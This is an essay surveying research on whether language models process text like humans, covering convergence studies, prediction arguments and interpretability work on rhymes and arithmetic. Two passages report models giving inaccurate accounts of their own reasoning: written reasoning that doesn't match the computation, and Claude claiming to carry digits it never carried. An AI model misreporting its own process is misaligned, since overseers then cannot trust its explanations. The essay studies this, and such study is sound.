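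Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. To compare two networks, they give both the same items, find each item's nearest neighbours in each network's representations, and calculate the share of neighbours that the networks have in common. Among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks were more similar to one another. When the items were Wikipedia images and their captions, better language models had more neighbours in common with vision models, although the language models had trained only on text.

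*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) later narrowed the finding by showing that larger networks can get higher similarity scores by chance. Representations with more numbers are more likely to match by accident, and networks with more layers give researchers more pairs of layers from which to pick the best score. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that any remaining similarity had to be accidental, and used those scores as a baseline. Measured against that baseline, the trend towards similarity in the overall layout of the representations largely disappeared. The networks still placed the same items near each other, but the distances between items did not match.

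*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison mixed up two questions, because the local test asked which items were related while the global tests asked about distances or similar quantities. The researchers added a global test of relations. For each network, they joined all the items into a single tree with the shortest possible total length, then checked which links two networks' trees shared. Better models agreed more on this test too, but the trend faded as the researchers required the distances to match more closely. So networks do converge beyond small neighbourhoods, but they converge on which things go together, which is a fairly loose kind of similarity.

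Success at a task may not be what makes representations similar. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) presents a simplified network whose equations can be solved exactly. Such networks can develop perfectly matching representations, although most of the equally good solutions don't match. The similarity must come partly from how training selects among the solutions, and brains may select differently. High similarity scores also don't establish what the representations are about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that methods based on correlation can't distinguish between contents that always occur together. If dark skies and rain coincided in all the data, two networks could match perfectly whether both tracked the sky, both tracked the rain, or each tracked a different one.

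The linguist Philip Resnik doubts that convergence extends to human language processing. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) discusses his thought experiment, in which aliens learn to produce language by reading everything that people have ever written, and scientists can examine the aliens' brains. Resnik asks why anyone would expect the mechanisms in those brains to correspond to human ones. He also thinks that contravariance suits vision better than language, because language breaks down into distinct subproblems. He points out that sharks find prey by sensing electric fields, while dolphins use echoes.

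Futrell and Mahowald reply that people seem to process sound, grammar and meaning together rather than as separate problems, which would make language more like vision. They add that dolphin scientists would learn a great deal from a shark whose brain they could examine, even if its mechanism turned out to be different. This is a good defence of studying language models, but they concede that the mechanisms could differ, which is what matters for premise 4. Catching prey in dark water is hard, and at least two mechanisms do it well. The aliens also differ from human writers because they learned from finished text and never needed to describe a sky they had seen. Scientists would have to examine the aliens' mechanisms to find out whether they resemble human ones.

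### Evidence about process

The pupils' matching answers don't show which method each one used, but their speed and mistakes can. Summing to 1,000 instead of 100 takes about ten times as long for a pupil who adds the numbers in turn, but hardly any longer for one who uses the formula. A pupil who skips 37 while adding writes 5,013, one who forgets to halve writes 10,100, and one who reads the wrong row of the table may write 4,950.

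Timing is harder to use with language models, because a transformer takes as many steps for an easy word as for a difficult one. The amount of intermediate reasoning a model writes down is a closer equivalent of a person's thinking time. But Richardson and colleagues point out that this reasoning often doesn't reflect the computation that produced the answer. Written reasoning is more informative when a problem is too hard for the model to solve without it.

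Richardson and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which Rmus and others gave thirty cognitive tasks to people and AI agents. Measures of how they went about each task distinguished the people from the agents, even on tasks where both performed equally well.

Unfamiliar inputs help to detect lookup, because a multiplication table that ends at 12 × 12 is no use for 13 × 12. In a 2022 experiment that Yetman discusses, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick showed a GPT model sixty pairs of colour codes and colour names from one part of the spectrum and asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its top three answers 34 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent when the pairs were random. The researchers then rotated the colour space, which gave every code the wrong name but preserved the relations among the colours. The model did just as well, at 36 percent. It couldn't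 have memorised those pairs, so it was probably using the structure of the colour space. Yetman considers such results strong evidence against pure lookup, though not proof of any particular alternative.

The most direct way to tell the processes apart is to change something inside the system and see what happens. Changing one row of the table alters one answer, while changing the formula alters all of them. According to Yetman, an internal state represents a feature of the world if it carries information about that feature, the system can use the information, and using it causes reliable behaviour related to the feature. A map of Toronto meets these conditions when someone navigates by it, but not when they use it to mop up spilled milk. To test whether a network's state represents a particular feature, researchers can alter the state and check whether the network's behaviour changes accordingly.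 If a state encodes the diarist's expectation of rain, changing it to an expectation of snow should change the next word to "snow", and perhaps lead to a mention of gloves in the next sentence.

A successful experiment of this kind would show that the network has a state with the right role. Showing that the diarist has a state that works the same way would take separate evidence. Nobody can edit a belief in a person's brain so precisely, so that evidence has to come mostly from people's errors, their timing and what they do in unfamiliar situations.

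## Whether predicting writers requires modelling their thoughts

A stronger argument for the claim rests on what a model needs in order to predict text well, rather than on the universal approximation theorem. Ilya Sutskever made this argument in March 2023, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked whether a model trained to predict human text could surpass human performance. Sutskever answered that "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" that produced that token. He argued that a model has to capture what causes the statistics of human writing in order to compress them. People write as they do because they have thoughts, feelings and ideas, so in his view a model should be able to deduce these from the text.

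The mixture formula makes it plausible that predicting writers requires modelling their thoughts, because a perfect model's output has to equal a sum over everything the writer might have seen, felt or intended. Sutskever argues that a model can't get close to that sum in practice without representing those possibilities.

### How well a model must predict

*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of an internet transcript in which a physics professor answers a student's question after thinking in silence. To predict the answer, a model would have to predict the professor's silent thoughts, including how the professor understands the question and applies what they know. The supplement concludes that a model that can predict such an answer the first time it appears must be able to reason about physics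 at least as well as the professor.

Whether predicting writers requires modelling their thoughts depends on how accurate the prediction has to be. Suppose a professor's answer to a physics question is 100 tokens long and only one token depends on the physics, the choice between "increases" and "decreases". A model that has learned how professors talk but can't do the physics gives each word a probability of 0.5, so its loss on that token is 0.69. A model that works out the answer has almost no loss there. Averaged over the answer, the difference is about 0.007 per token. If one passage in a thousand is like this, the difference over the whole training text is about 0.000007 per token. A model could therefore have an excellent average loss and still be unable to do the physics.

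Training slightly favours a model that can do the physics, but a better grasp of grammar or style may lower the loss more for the same number of parameters. As models improve, they master the easier regularities and hard cases make up more of the remaining loss, which strengthens the argument that predicting writers requires modelling their thoughts. The argument rests on an unstated premise that a given model already predicts so well that no simpler method could match it. That may be true when the text depends on the writer's mood but false when it depends on a professor's reasoning about physics.

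### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Andreas, whose artificial encyclopedia showed a network inferring an author's type, proposes a more specific account of what a model might infer. It uses the belief-desire-intention model, which comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman. An agent has beliefs B about the state of the world and desires D about how it should be. From these the agent forms an intention I, and if the intention is to communicate, it results in an utterance U. A collection of texts then arises in three steps:

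(B, D) ~ p(agent)
I ~ p(intention | B, D)
U ~ p(utterance | I)

Someone might believe it will rain, want a friend to stay dry, decide to warn the friend, and write "Bring an umbrella". The training data contain only the written words. Andreas claims that current models sometimes infer "approximate, partial representations" of the writer's belief, desire and intention, and that these representations then influence what the models write, as the writer's own states would.

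Andreas illustrates the need for such inferences with the opening "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Hardly anyone has written this, so a model has to predict what else a person with that belief would believe, rather than rely on how people usually continue. In another example, a version of GPT-3 continued a story about Pat, who is watching someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt described Pat as a physicist, the model wrote that Pat expected them to fall at the same rate. When the prompt said Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat expected the ball to land first, and added that Pat was wrong. The model kept a person's belief separate from the facts, though these are single samples about a character rather than an author.

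For desires, Andreas cites a 2022 test by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans that uses questions whose most common answer online is false. With an ordinary prompt, a model answered about 38 percent of them truthfully. The figure rose to 58 percent when the prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith who had deliberated carefully, and fell below 20 percent when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. Neither prompt gave facts about the test questions. The model's answers depended on the kind of author the prompt suggested, but the model may have recognised a genre of writing rather than an author's wish to be truthful.

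A model also acquires these states in a different order from a person. Someone who writes that rutabagas are sentient normally believes it before starting the sentence. A model sampling its own text has no such commitment until it happens to draw the word "sentient", which then constrains the text that follows. Andreas describes the evidence as covering narrow parts of belief, desire and intention, and doesn't claim that models are like people in general.

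### The sentiment neuron

*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) describes an early example of a model that represents something about the people whose writing it was trained on. The network was trained on Amazon reviews without their star ratings, yet one of the 4,096 numbers in its internal state tracked sentiment. A threshold on that number separated positive from negative IMDb film reviews with 92.3 percent accuracy, compared with 92.9 percent for a classifier that used all 4,096 numbers.

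The researchers then held the number at a positive or negative value while the network wrote reviews. The reviews' sentiment mostly matched the value, though one of the negative samples began "Great little item".

The accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because an older classifier that used only sequences of up to three words scored 91.9 percent on the same test. On Yelp business reviews, a classifier based on the 500,000 most common word sequences scored 95.6 percent, against the network's 95.2. Wording alone provides nearly all the information about sentiment, so the neuron might represent only the tone of the text. The experiment on generated reviews is better evidence, because it shows that the network used the neuron's value when generating text.

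Andreas interprets the neuron as representing the author's intention to convey a positive or negative attitude. This is easier to defend than the claim that it represents how the author felt. A paid reviewer who praises a blender they hate still intends to convey a positive attitude, and may write exactly what a satisfied customer would, in which case no model could tell the two apart from the review alone.

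### Intentions that models represent but don't act on

A newer experiment tested separately whether models represent an intention and whether they act on it. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, wrote pairs of messages in which someone shares something they made. Both messages end with the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now," but the sender first expresses pride in the object in one and asks for blunt criticism in the other. Kwon trained a linear classifier to read a model's internal state just before it replied and infer what the sender wanted, then tested the classifier on phrasings it had not seen.

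The classifier was right every time in all six chatbot models, while one given only a list of the words in the message was right 48 percent of the time, no better than chance. In two base models the accuracy was 99 percent, so those models had learned to represent the sender's wish in pretraining. Kwon also wrote messages that never stated the wish and only hinted at it, for example by saying that the object was a birthday present for the sender's mother or was going into a portfolio. On these messages, accuracy was 87 to 95 percent, compared with 65 percent for the classifier given only the words.

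The models' replies didn't always follow the sender's intention. Three of the six models offered unrequested feedback to 35 to 43 percent of the proud senders, and the others did so for 7 to 18 percent. When Kwon altered the internal state of one of the three worse models along a direction related to the sender's wish, the share of proud senders who got unrequested feedback fell from 35 to 2 percent. But in two of those three models, the same kind of change also removed most of the feedback that other senders had explicitly requested. When the classifier had to tell senders who wanted support from those who wanted help with a problem, it was right 71 to 86 percent of the time, but altering the state along the direction it had found worked no better than altering it at random.

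By Yetman's standard, a state represents something only if the system can use the information the state carries. Kwon gives strong evidence that the information is present, at least for short, mostly templated messages, but the evidence that models use it is mixed. People also often notice that a friend wants praise and offer advice anyway, so sometimes failing to use such information doesn't in itself distinguish models from people. More important for premise 4, the models only had to read the messages well, not write them as the senders did.

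### Why predicting a writer differs from being one

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, agrees that prediction pushes a model to learn what produced the text, but concludes that predicting a writer is a different task from being one, and often much harder. One of his examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes followed by the primes, which poses the same problem as Cao and Vempala's sentence about factoring.

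Another example uses a hash function, which turns any text into a scrambled string and is easy to compute but extremely hard to reverse. Suppose a writer chooses a random password of eight lowercase letters and publishes its hash followed by the password. The writer runs the function once. A model predicting the password from the hash by trying the possibilities one by one would need about 100 billion runs on average.

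Ordinary text can be harder to predict than to write. A scientist writing the results section of a paper only has to observe what happened in an experiment and write it down, but a model predicting that section would need to know how the experiment would turn out. A person may also spend an hour writing a rap verse, while a model has only a fixed number of computational steps to predict each token.

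Yudkowsky's argument about mistakes bears most directly on whether models think like humans. A person can write that 7 × 8 is 54 without understanding their own errors, but a model that predicts the "54" needs to know how that person tends to go wrong, and may well know the right answer too. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who accurately plays someone, mistakes included, without being prone to those mistakes herself. He concludes that because the two tasks differ so much, it would be surprising if models ended up thinking the way humans do.

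The argument shows that perfect prediction would require abilities that writers don't have. It shows much less about existing models, as the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano pointed out in a reply to Yudkowsky. He imagined a game of rock paper scissors in which a player sees an encrypted version of the opponent's move in advance. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, but a player who ignores the message and chooses at random still wins a third of the time. We can't infer how that player thinks from how hard it is to play perfectly. The same applies to Sutskever's argument, because perfect prediction may require understanding the writer even if the predictions a model actually makes do not.

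### Copying the writer's steps

Christiano agreed that a perfect predictor would probably think very differently from people. For imperfect models, he asked how a model does its most useful thinking. It might work something out by its own methods and use the result to predict what a person would write, or it might predict the steps a person would write down and reach the right conclusion because those steps lead to it.

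Christiano suggested testing whether a model copies human reasoning by having it predict the outcome of a news story directly, then having it predict how a person would reason step by step about the outcome. If the second method gives better answers, some of the model's ability comes from copying. He expected each method to be better in some ways. Sutskever had told Patel that models were bad at silently reasoning through several steps but quite good when they could think out loud, which fits the idea that they copy human reasoning.

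Writing out steps gives a transformer more computation, which might improve its answers even if the steps weren't much like a person's. A fair test of whether the human reasoning itself helps would have to give the model the same extra computation without that reasoning. Even a model that copied written reasoning perfectly would be copying what people put on paper, usually after removing false starts.

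Another AI safety researcher, Jan Kulveit, argued in the same discussion that limited computing power can favour copying the process behind the writing. No real predictor can model everything, so it has to focus on what improves its predictions most. Predicting someone's random slips would take a huge amount of computation, and a limited model would do better to ignore them. But Kulveit said the simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to emulate the process that caused it.

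A pupil who forgets to halve when summing the numbers from 1 to n writes 10,100 for n = 100, 2,550 for n = 50 and 420 for n = 20. To predict these answers, a model could store each one separately, or it could calculate n(n + 1) without halving, as the pupil does. The second method is more efficient and also works for values of n that were not in the training data. That efficiency is why the model and the pupil share an algorithm in this case.

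Kulveit thought that limits could also push a model towards very unhuman methods, because what is easy for a brain may be hard for a network. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a 2026 essay by Scott Alexander, describes a real case. Researchers at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude predicts line breaks in text of a fixed width. A person at a typewriter can see the edge of the page, but Claude has to keep track of how many characters the current line contains. It represents this number as a position on a helix in a six-dimensional space and uses rotations to compare it with the line width, a method that the text's writer almost certainly didn't use.

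Alexander uses the example to argue that training a model to predict tokens doesn't determine how it thinks, just as natural selection shaped human brains for reproduction without making people think about reproduction when they do arithmetic. He adds that the brain also learns largely by predicting its sensory input. If so, models and brains are trained in similar ways, but they predict different things with different machinery, so the similarity alone is weak evidence that they use the same steps.

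### Whether the training text limits ability

Yudkowsky's examples show that the loss function does not limit a model trained to imitate people to the ability of the best writers in its training text, since its predictions can keep improving long after it has matched every writer. Sutskever suggested that a model could also surpass those writers if asked what a person with great insight and wisdom would do, even if no such person exists, because it could extrapolate from ordinary people.

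In the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, one commenter argued that a model trained only on human chess games would learn to play like humans and lose badly to a program built to win. Another, Tom Shlomi, replied that texts often give the outcome before the events that led to it. If the game records name the winner first, a user can ask a good enough model for a game that White wins and get better moves than the players usually made. The chess experiment with low-temperature sampling has since shown that a model can outplay everyone it learned from, although only by cancelling out their individual mistakes.

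Models have now also produced important work that no person had written. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made about a problem he posed in 1946. The problem is how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Evenly spaced points in a row give n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found that a suitably scaled grid gives n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that it must do so in every arrangement. The model disproved this by showing that, for infinitely many values of n, some arrangement has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014.

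In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), Alon, Bloom and colleagues checked and simplified the proof. Erdős's grid can be described with the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with a sequence of increasingly complex number systems. Specialists already knew that such systems exist, but the model used them in a new way. Most experts had believed the conjecture, so a model that only reproduced their view would have tried to prove it.

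The result refutes the idea that a model can't go beyond the writing it was trained on, but it doesn't show that people couldn't have found the proof. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the mathematicians who checked it, believes that a group with the right expertise would have found a counterexample given a similar amount of time, but thinks there was no particular reason for anyone to assemble such a group.

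### What the proof reveals about the process

The mathematicians found the model's work humanlike in some ways but not in others. Arul Shankar called the proof very "human", though extremely ingenious. The model's written reasoning moved quickly through ideas from many areas of mathematics, then developed the crucial one methodically. Jacob Tsimerman had once looked briefly for a counterexample and considered using number systems of increasing complexity, but found the approach intimidating. He suggested that AI systems may be able to pursue such difficult approaches for longer without getting overwhelmed. Timothy Gowers saw no obvious sign in the written reasoning that the model searched less efficiently than people do, but noted that it might have done much more thinking for each step than it wrote down.

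OpenAI's model generated its proof in a single attempt. A differently organised system later reached the same central idea. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes this system, in which many agents based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on the problem without internet access. Over 15 rounds, the system carried forward partial results, objections and failed attempts, and used them to choose what to try next. Since two such different searches led to much the same construction, we can't tell from the construction which kind of search produced it, or whether either search resembled a mathematician's. At most, the systems and a human who found the same proof would be weakly equivalent on this problem.

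It is also unclear how much predicting human text contributed to the result. OpenAI says its model is a general-purpose reasoning model that it didn't train specifically for mathematics. Developers usually train such models with rewards for correct answers as well as on human writing, and rewards can make a model write something other than what it predicts. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?* gives the example of a model that correctly predicts a dirty joke will end in a swear word but writes a different punchline because its training discouraged swearing.

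Rewards can strengthen both steps that a model copied from people and steps that no person would take, if those steps tend to produce correct answers. A reasoning model may therefore start with human methods and gradually move away from them, even while its proofs still look human.

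## Whether models go beyond surface statistics

Many critics doubt that language models contain anything as elaborate as a method, human or otherwise. They think a model captures only surface statistics, meaning patterns in which tokens occur near which others. Anyone could compute these patterns by counting, without modeling whatever produced the text.

### What counting can do

The standard example of a model limited to surface statistics is an n-gram model, which predicts each token from the n − 1 tokens before it by using counts from a corpus. Suppose "looked like" occurs ten times in a small corpus, followed by "rain" four times, "fun" four times and "snow" twice. After "I took an umbrella because it looked like", a 3-gram model gives "rain" and "fun" the same probability, 0.4, because it uses only the last two tokens and so ignores "umbrella".

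A 6-gram model predicts each token from the five before it, but most possible five-token contexts never occur in the training text. When a context is missing, an n-gram model usually falls back on a shorter one.

Counting which tokens follow which doesn't work for arithmetic. Suppose a corpus contains many sums with 4,817 and many with 2,395, but never the two together. After "4,817 + 2,395 =", a counting model can only use what followed "2,395 =" in other sums, which gives it no reason to predict 7,212. Guerzhoy notes that no n-gram model with a fixed n can add two arbitrary whole numbers. If every digit and symbol is a token, the last five tokens of both "3000+2000=" and "4000+2000=" are "2000=". A model that uses only those five tokens has to make the same prediction for both, although one answer begins with 5 and the other with 6. A model with a longer window has the same problem with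 longer numbers.

The critics' claim that language models learn just surface statistics is interesting only if it means that models do something like counting, perhaps with longer contexts and some tolerance for similar words. A model's probabilities are statistics in the broad sense that the model learned them from text, but if "surface statistics" covered everything a network could learn from text, no discovery could count against the claim.

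### Parrots, photocopies and flattened strings

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, describe a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, according to how those forms tend to combine. They accept that transformers take in far more text than n-gram models and can stay on topic for paragraphs, but they argue that the coherence comes from the reader. People who talk to each other have intentions and keep track of what the other person believes. Readers likewise form a partial picture of who wrote a text and why, even if they have never met the writer. In the paper's account, they do this out of habit with a model's text too, although nobody had the intentions they imagine.

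One piece of evidence is that models of the time passed tests of language understanding by using accidental cues in the questions, which researchers showed by removing the cues. Bender and colleagues also argue that a language model's text can't be based on a model of the world or of the reader, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. They infer what is inside a network from what it was trained on. The networks in Andreas's and Kwon's experiments are counterexamples, since training on text gave them internal states that tracked an author's type or a sender's wish.

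In *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, Chiang (2023) suggests that ChatGPT is a lossy copy of the text on the web. Lossy compression saves space by discarding some of the original and reconstructing something similar. Chiang's example is a photocopier at a German construction company. In 2013 workers there copied a floor plan with three rooms of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, and the copy labelled all three as 14.13 because the photocopier had stored a single image for labels that looked alike. On this view, ChatGPT's false statements are like the wrong labels, which are readable and can be detected only by comparison with the original. Because the model rephrases its sources instead of quoting them, it resembles a student who has understood the material.

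The link between prediction and compression is exact. A token that a model gives probability q can be stored in about −log₂ q bits, so "rain" takes one bit at a probability of 0.5 and two bits at 0.25. Lowering the loss on a text therefore reduces the space needed to store it. Chiang recognises that compression can count against the deflationary reading, because the best way to compress a file of a million sums would probably be to work out the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator program. That program would also solve sums that aren't in the file.

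Chiang's evidence that language models hadn't gone beyond surface statistics came from GPT-3, which almost always added two-digit numbers correctly but got only about 10 percent of five-digit problems right. It hadn't simply memorised the answers, since few web pages contain "245 + 821". Its mistakes suggested that it didn't carry the 1, although many web pages explain carrying. Chiang concluded that it had learned a superficial approximation of arithmetic. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and later models have no difficulty with five-digit sums.

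Chiang also proposed a test of the comparison with lossy compression, which would no longer apply if models began to produce text good enough to train new models on. Developers now routinely train models on text from other models. Olmo 3's Think version, for example, was trained on other models' solutions and lost much of its variety afterward. This is a little like the loss from copying a copy, but the developers wouldn't have used the solutions if doing so had only made the model worse.

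Linguists in Noam Chomsky's tradition object on different grounds. Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are not about natural language*, describe language models as probabilistic models of "flattened" strings of words. They consider this approach old, since Andrei Markov had analysed the sequence of vowels and consonants in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* by 1913. They argue that human language depends on a recursive mental function that builds phrases inside other phrases, and that this hierarchical structure determines meaning. They add that children develop this function from little input, while language models need enormous amounts of text.

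They add that people, unlike models, distinguish possible from impossible languages. An impossible language has a rule that no human language uses, such as one based on counting words instead of on phrases. Julie Kallini and colleagues, including Futrell and Mahowald, reported in 2024 that language models learned English more easily than altered versions of it. Bolhuis and colleagues reply that the hardest version put words in random order, so it wasn't a language, and that later studies found models learned backwards English as well as normal English. Futrell and Mahowald answer that every altered version in the 2024 study was harder for the models to learn than English. They also point to a 2003 experiment in which people learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real one. Bolhuis and colleagues cite the same experiment as support for their own view,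 because real and impossible rules had different effects on activity in Broca's area, a brain region involved in language.

This dispute is mainly about which languages are easy to learn. A network that could learn backwards English as well as ordinary English might still represent the phrases of ordinary English, just as someone who can learn both chess and draughts may understand both.

### From strings to structure

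Futrell and Mahowald think much of the scepticism rests on one mistaken argument, which they call the String Statistics Strawman. People who make this argument say that language is a system that generates sentences from structures, while language models are statistical models trained on strings. They add that Chomsky showed in 1957 that string statistics can't characterise such a system, and conclude that language models don't model language.

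Researchers who think models go beyond surface statistics accept that models are probabilistic and train on strings, but deny that this limits them to representing strings. Children learn to speak from sound waves, they argue, and can still represent more than sounds. They also argue that Chomsky's demonstration doesn't carry over to transformers, because it was about simple models that predict a word from the few before it, and transformers can use much more of the preceding text.

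A system can be both probabilistic and hierarchical. For example, a grammar for brackets could write "()" with probability 0.6, and otherwise write an opening bracket, a complete expression made by the same rules, and a closing bracket. It would then produce "(())" with probability 0.24 and "((()))" with probability 0.096. The grammar is recursive, and it assigns a probability to every string. To predict the next symbol, a system has to track how many brackets are still open. A model that only counts which symbols follow each pair of symbols can't distinguish "(())", which is complete, from "((())", which needs another bracket, because both end in "))".

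This shows only that a network trained on strings could represent structure, as Futrell and Mahowald acknowledge. Whether one does has to be tested, and the answer can depend on the training. In one test, networks had to turn statements such as "The dog that is barking is hungry" into questions. A rule based on word order moves the first "is" to the front and gives "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" The correct rule is hierarchical and moves the main clause's "is". Tom McCoy and colleagues found in 2018 that recurrent networks trained specifically to make questions learned the rule based on word order. Kabir Ahuja and colleagues later used the same data but trained their networks to predict every token, as language models do, and these learned the hierarchical rule.

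### Looking inside a network

The best-known early evidence came from the board game Othello, in which players place discs on a grid and flip any of their opponent's discs that they trap. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. It learned to predict legal moves with an error rate of about 0.01 percent. The researchers trained classifiers, called probes, to infer the contents of each square from the network's internal state, and found that the network was keeping track of the board. When they altered that state to change a disc, the predicted moves changed to suit the new position. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues showed that the representation was linear, which makes it easy to read and edit (Ma and Rui, 2026, *Where's the Plan?*).

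The board is a latent variable, since it determines which moves are legal but doesn't appear in the list of moves. So the Othello network is a clear counterexample to the claim that training on sequences can yield only surface statistics. It is much weaker evidence that networks learn mental processes, because most of the training games consisted of random legal moves, with no player's reasoning behind them to learn.

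Researchers have since developed tools for tracing computations in full-sized language models. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in 2024. Single neurons are hard to interpret because each one responds to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for parts of the model, built from 30 million "features" that often each stand for one recognisable concept. They traced which features affected which others on a given prompt, then tested the resulting hypothesis by strengthening or suppressing those features in the original model.

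Researchers prompted a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer changed to "Sacramento". Along with the two-step inference through Texas, a more direct association between Dallas and Austin contributed to the original answer.

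Another experiment asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Much of the computation used features that were active in all three languages. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" found using an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in each language. The three prompts share almost no words, so counts of neighbouring words would not explain why the same change worked in all of them.

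These examples were selected from the cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that it gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small part of the mechanism. The examples show that such computations occur in this model, but not how common they are.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

A poet writing a rhyming couplet may choose the last word first and then find a line that leads to it. The finished poem doesn't record this order. But if poets do write this way, guessing the rhyme early helps predict the words before it, so next-token training could favour a network that makes this guess.

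Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also helped produce "like" earlier in that line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise until it needed a rhyme.

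In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with that word 70 percent of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With the "green" features active, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", so the change affected the whole line. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Their method may have missed some, or the model may not always plan.

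Studies of open models in 2026 suggest that this mechanism is far from universal. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if an internal state both makes it produce a particular later word and shapes the words in between so that the later word fits. For example, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" should write "an" because "accountant" comes next. In Alibaba's Qwen-3 family, versions with up to 1.7 billion parameters always wrote "a", while the 14-billion-parameter version correctly wrote "an" more than 80 percent of the time. Turning off features for the planned word made that version fail more often, and multiplying those features by five often corrected models' failures. Even the larger models seldom planned far ahead when they completed couplets, although they rhymed more than half the time.

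Ma and Rui tested models with up to 70 billion parameters. They trained probes to predict the coming rhyme from a model's internal state at the line break, and the probes worked well in the largest model of each of three families. They then replaced that state with one from a poem with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in up to 63 percent of lines in Google's Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Those two models continued to draw on the last word of the first line, and changing the state at that word did change the rhyme. All three models therefore encoded the rhyme at the line break, but only Gemma used it there.

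*What's the plan?* (2026) found a similar difference between two smaller models. In Gemma 2 9B, a feature that responded to words rhyming with "night" also responded at the line break after the first line, where a rhyme was still to come, but not after the second line. A comparable feature in Llama 3.1 8B responded to the words but not specifically at the line break.

In very small models, the line break seems to have no role in choosing the rhyme. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tested four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. When a word's features were strengthened at the line break, the models usually put that word first in the new line instead of last, as they did in 703 of 720 samples under one condition. Replacing the entire internal state there with one from a poem with a different rhyme changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was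 replaced. Jacopin takes this as a limit on how far the Claude result generalises, not as a refutation.

The models in these studies learned from similar kinds of text and can all write couplets, but they produce the rhyme in different ways. Claude's process resembles that of a poet who chooses the last word first. If the training text alone determined the process, Gemma and Qwen should have learned the same one.

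### Adding without carrying

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. Most people learn at school to add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1. The model instead used parallel paths. One estimated the size of the answer and activated a feature for sums near 92. Another dealt only with the last digits. In that path, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 led to an answer ending in 5. If the estimate is right to within five, the only possible answer ending in 5 is 95.

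When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is how people do the sum, but not how the model did it. They explain that a model learns to give explanations by imitating those in its training data, while it learns to add through whatever parameter changes reduce the loss. The model had learned what people write about the process without learning the process itself, which is direct evidence against premise 4.

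The feature for 6 and 9 is also evidence against the idea that the model only strings familiar words together, because it was active in texts that contained no written sum. In one citation of the journal *Polymer*, volume 36, the model had to predict the year of publication. The journal began in 1960, so the right answer was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Claude 3.5 Haiku gets the answer right in this example without carrying, although Chiang saw GPT-3's failure to carry as a sign that it hadn't learned arithmetic.

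Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2024, after studying arithmetic in several open models, including Llama 3. They found that a small share of the neurons accounted for most of the correct answers. Each of these neurons responded to a simple pattern, such as one of the numbers falling within a certain range, and raised the probability of the answers that fitted. It took many of them together to solve a problem. The researchers called this a "bag of heuristics" and concluded that the models were using neither memorised answers nor a general algorithm.

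These heuristics are more than surface statistics because they depend on the values of the numbers, so they work for sums the model has never seen. But unlike the school method, which works for numbers of any length, they may fail outside the range the model learned. Both studies looked at what a network does in a single pass, without written steps. A model that writes out a long sum column by column can follow the school method, much as a person does.

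### Orbits without gravity

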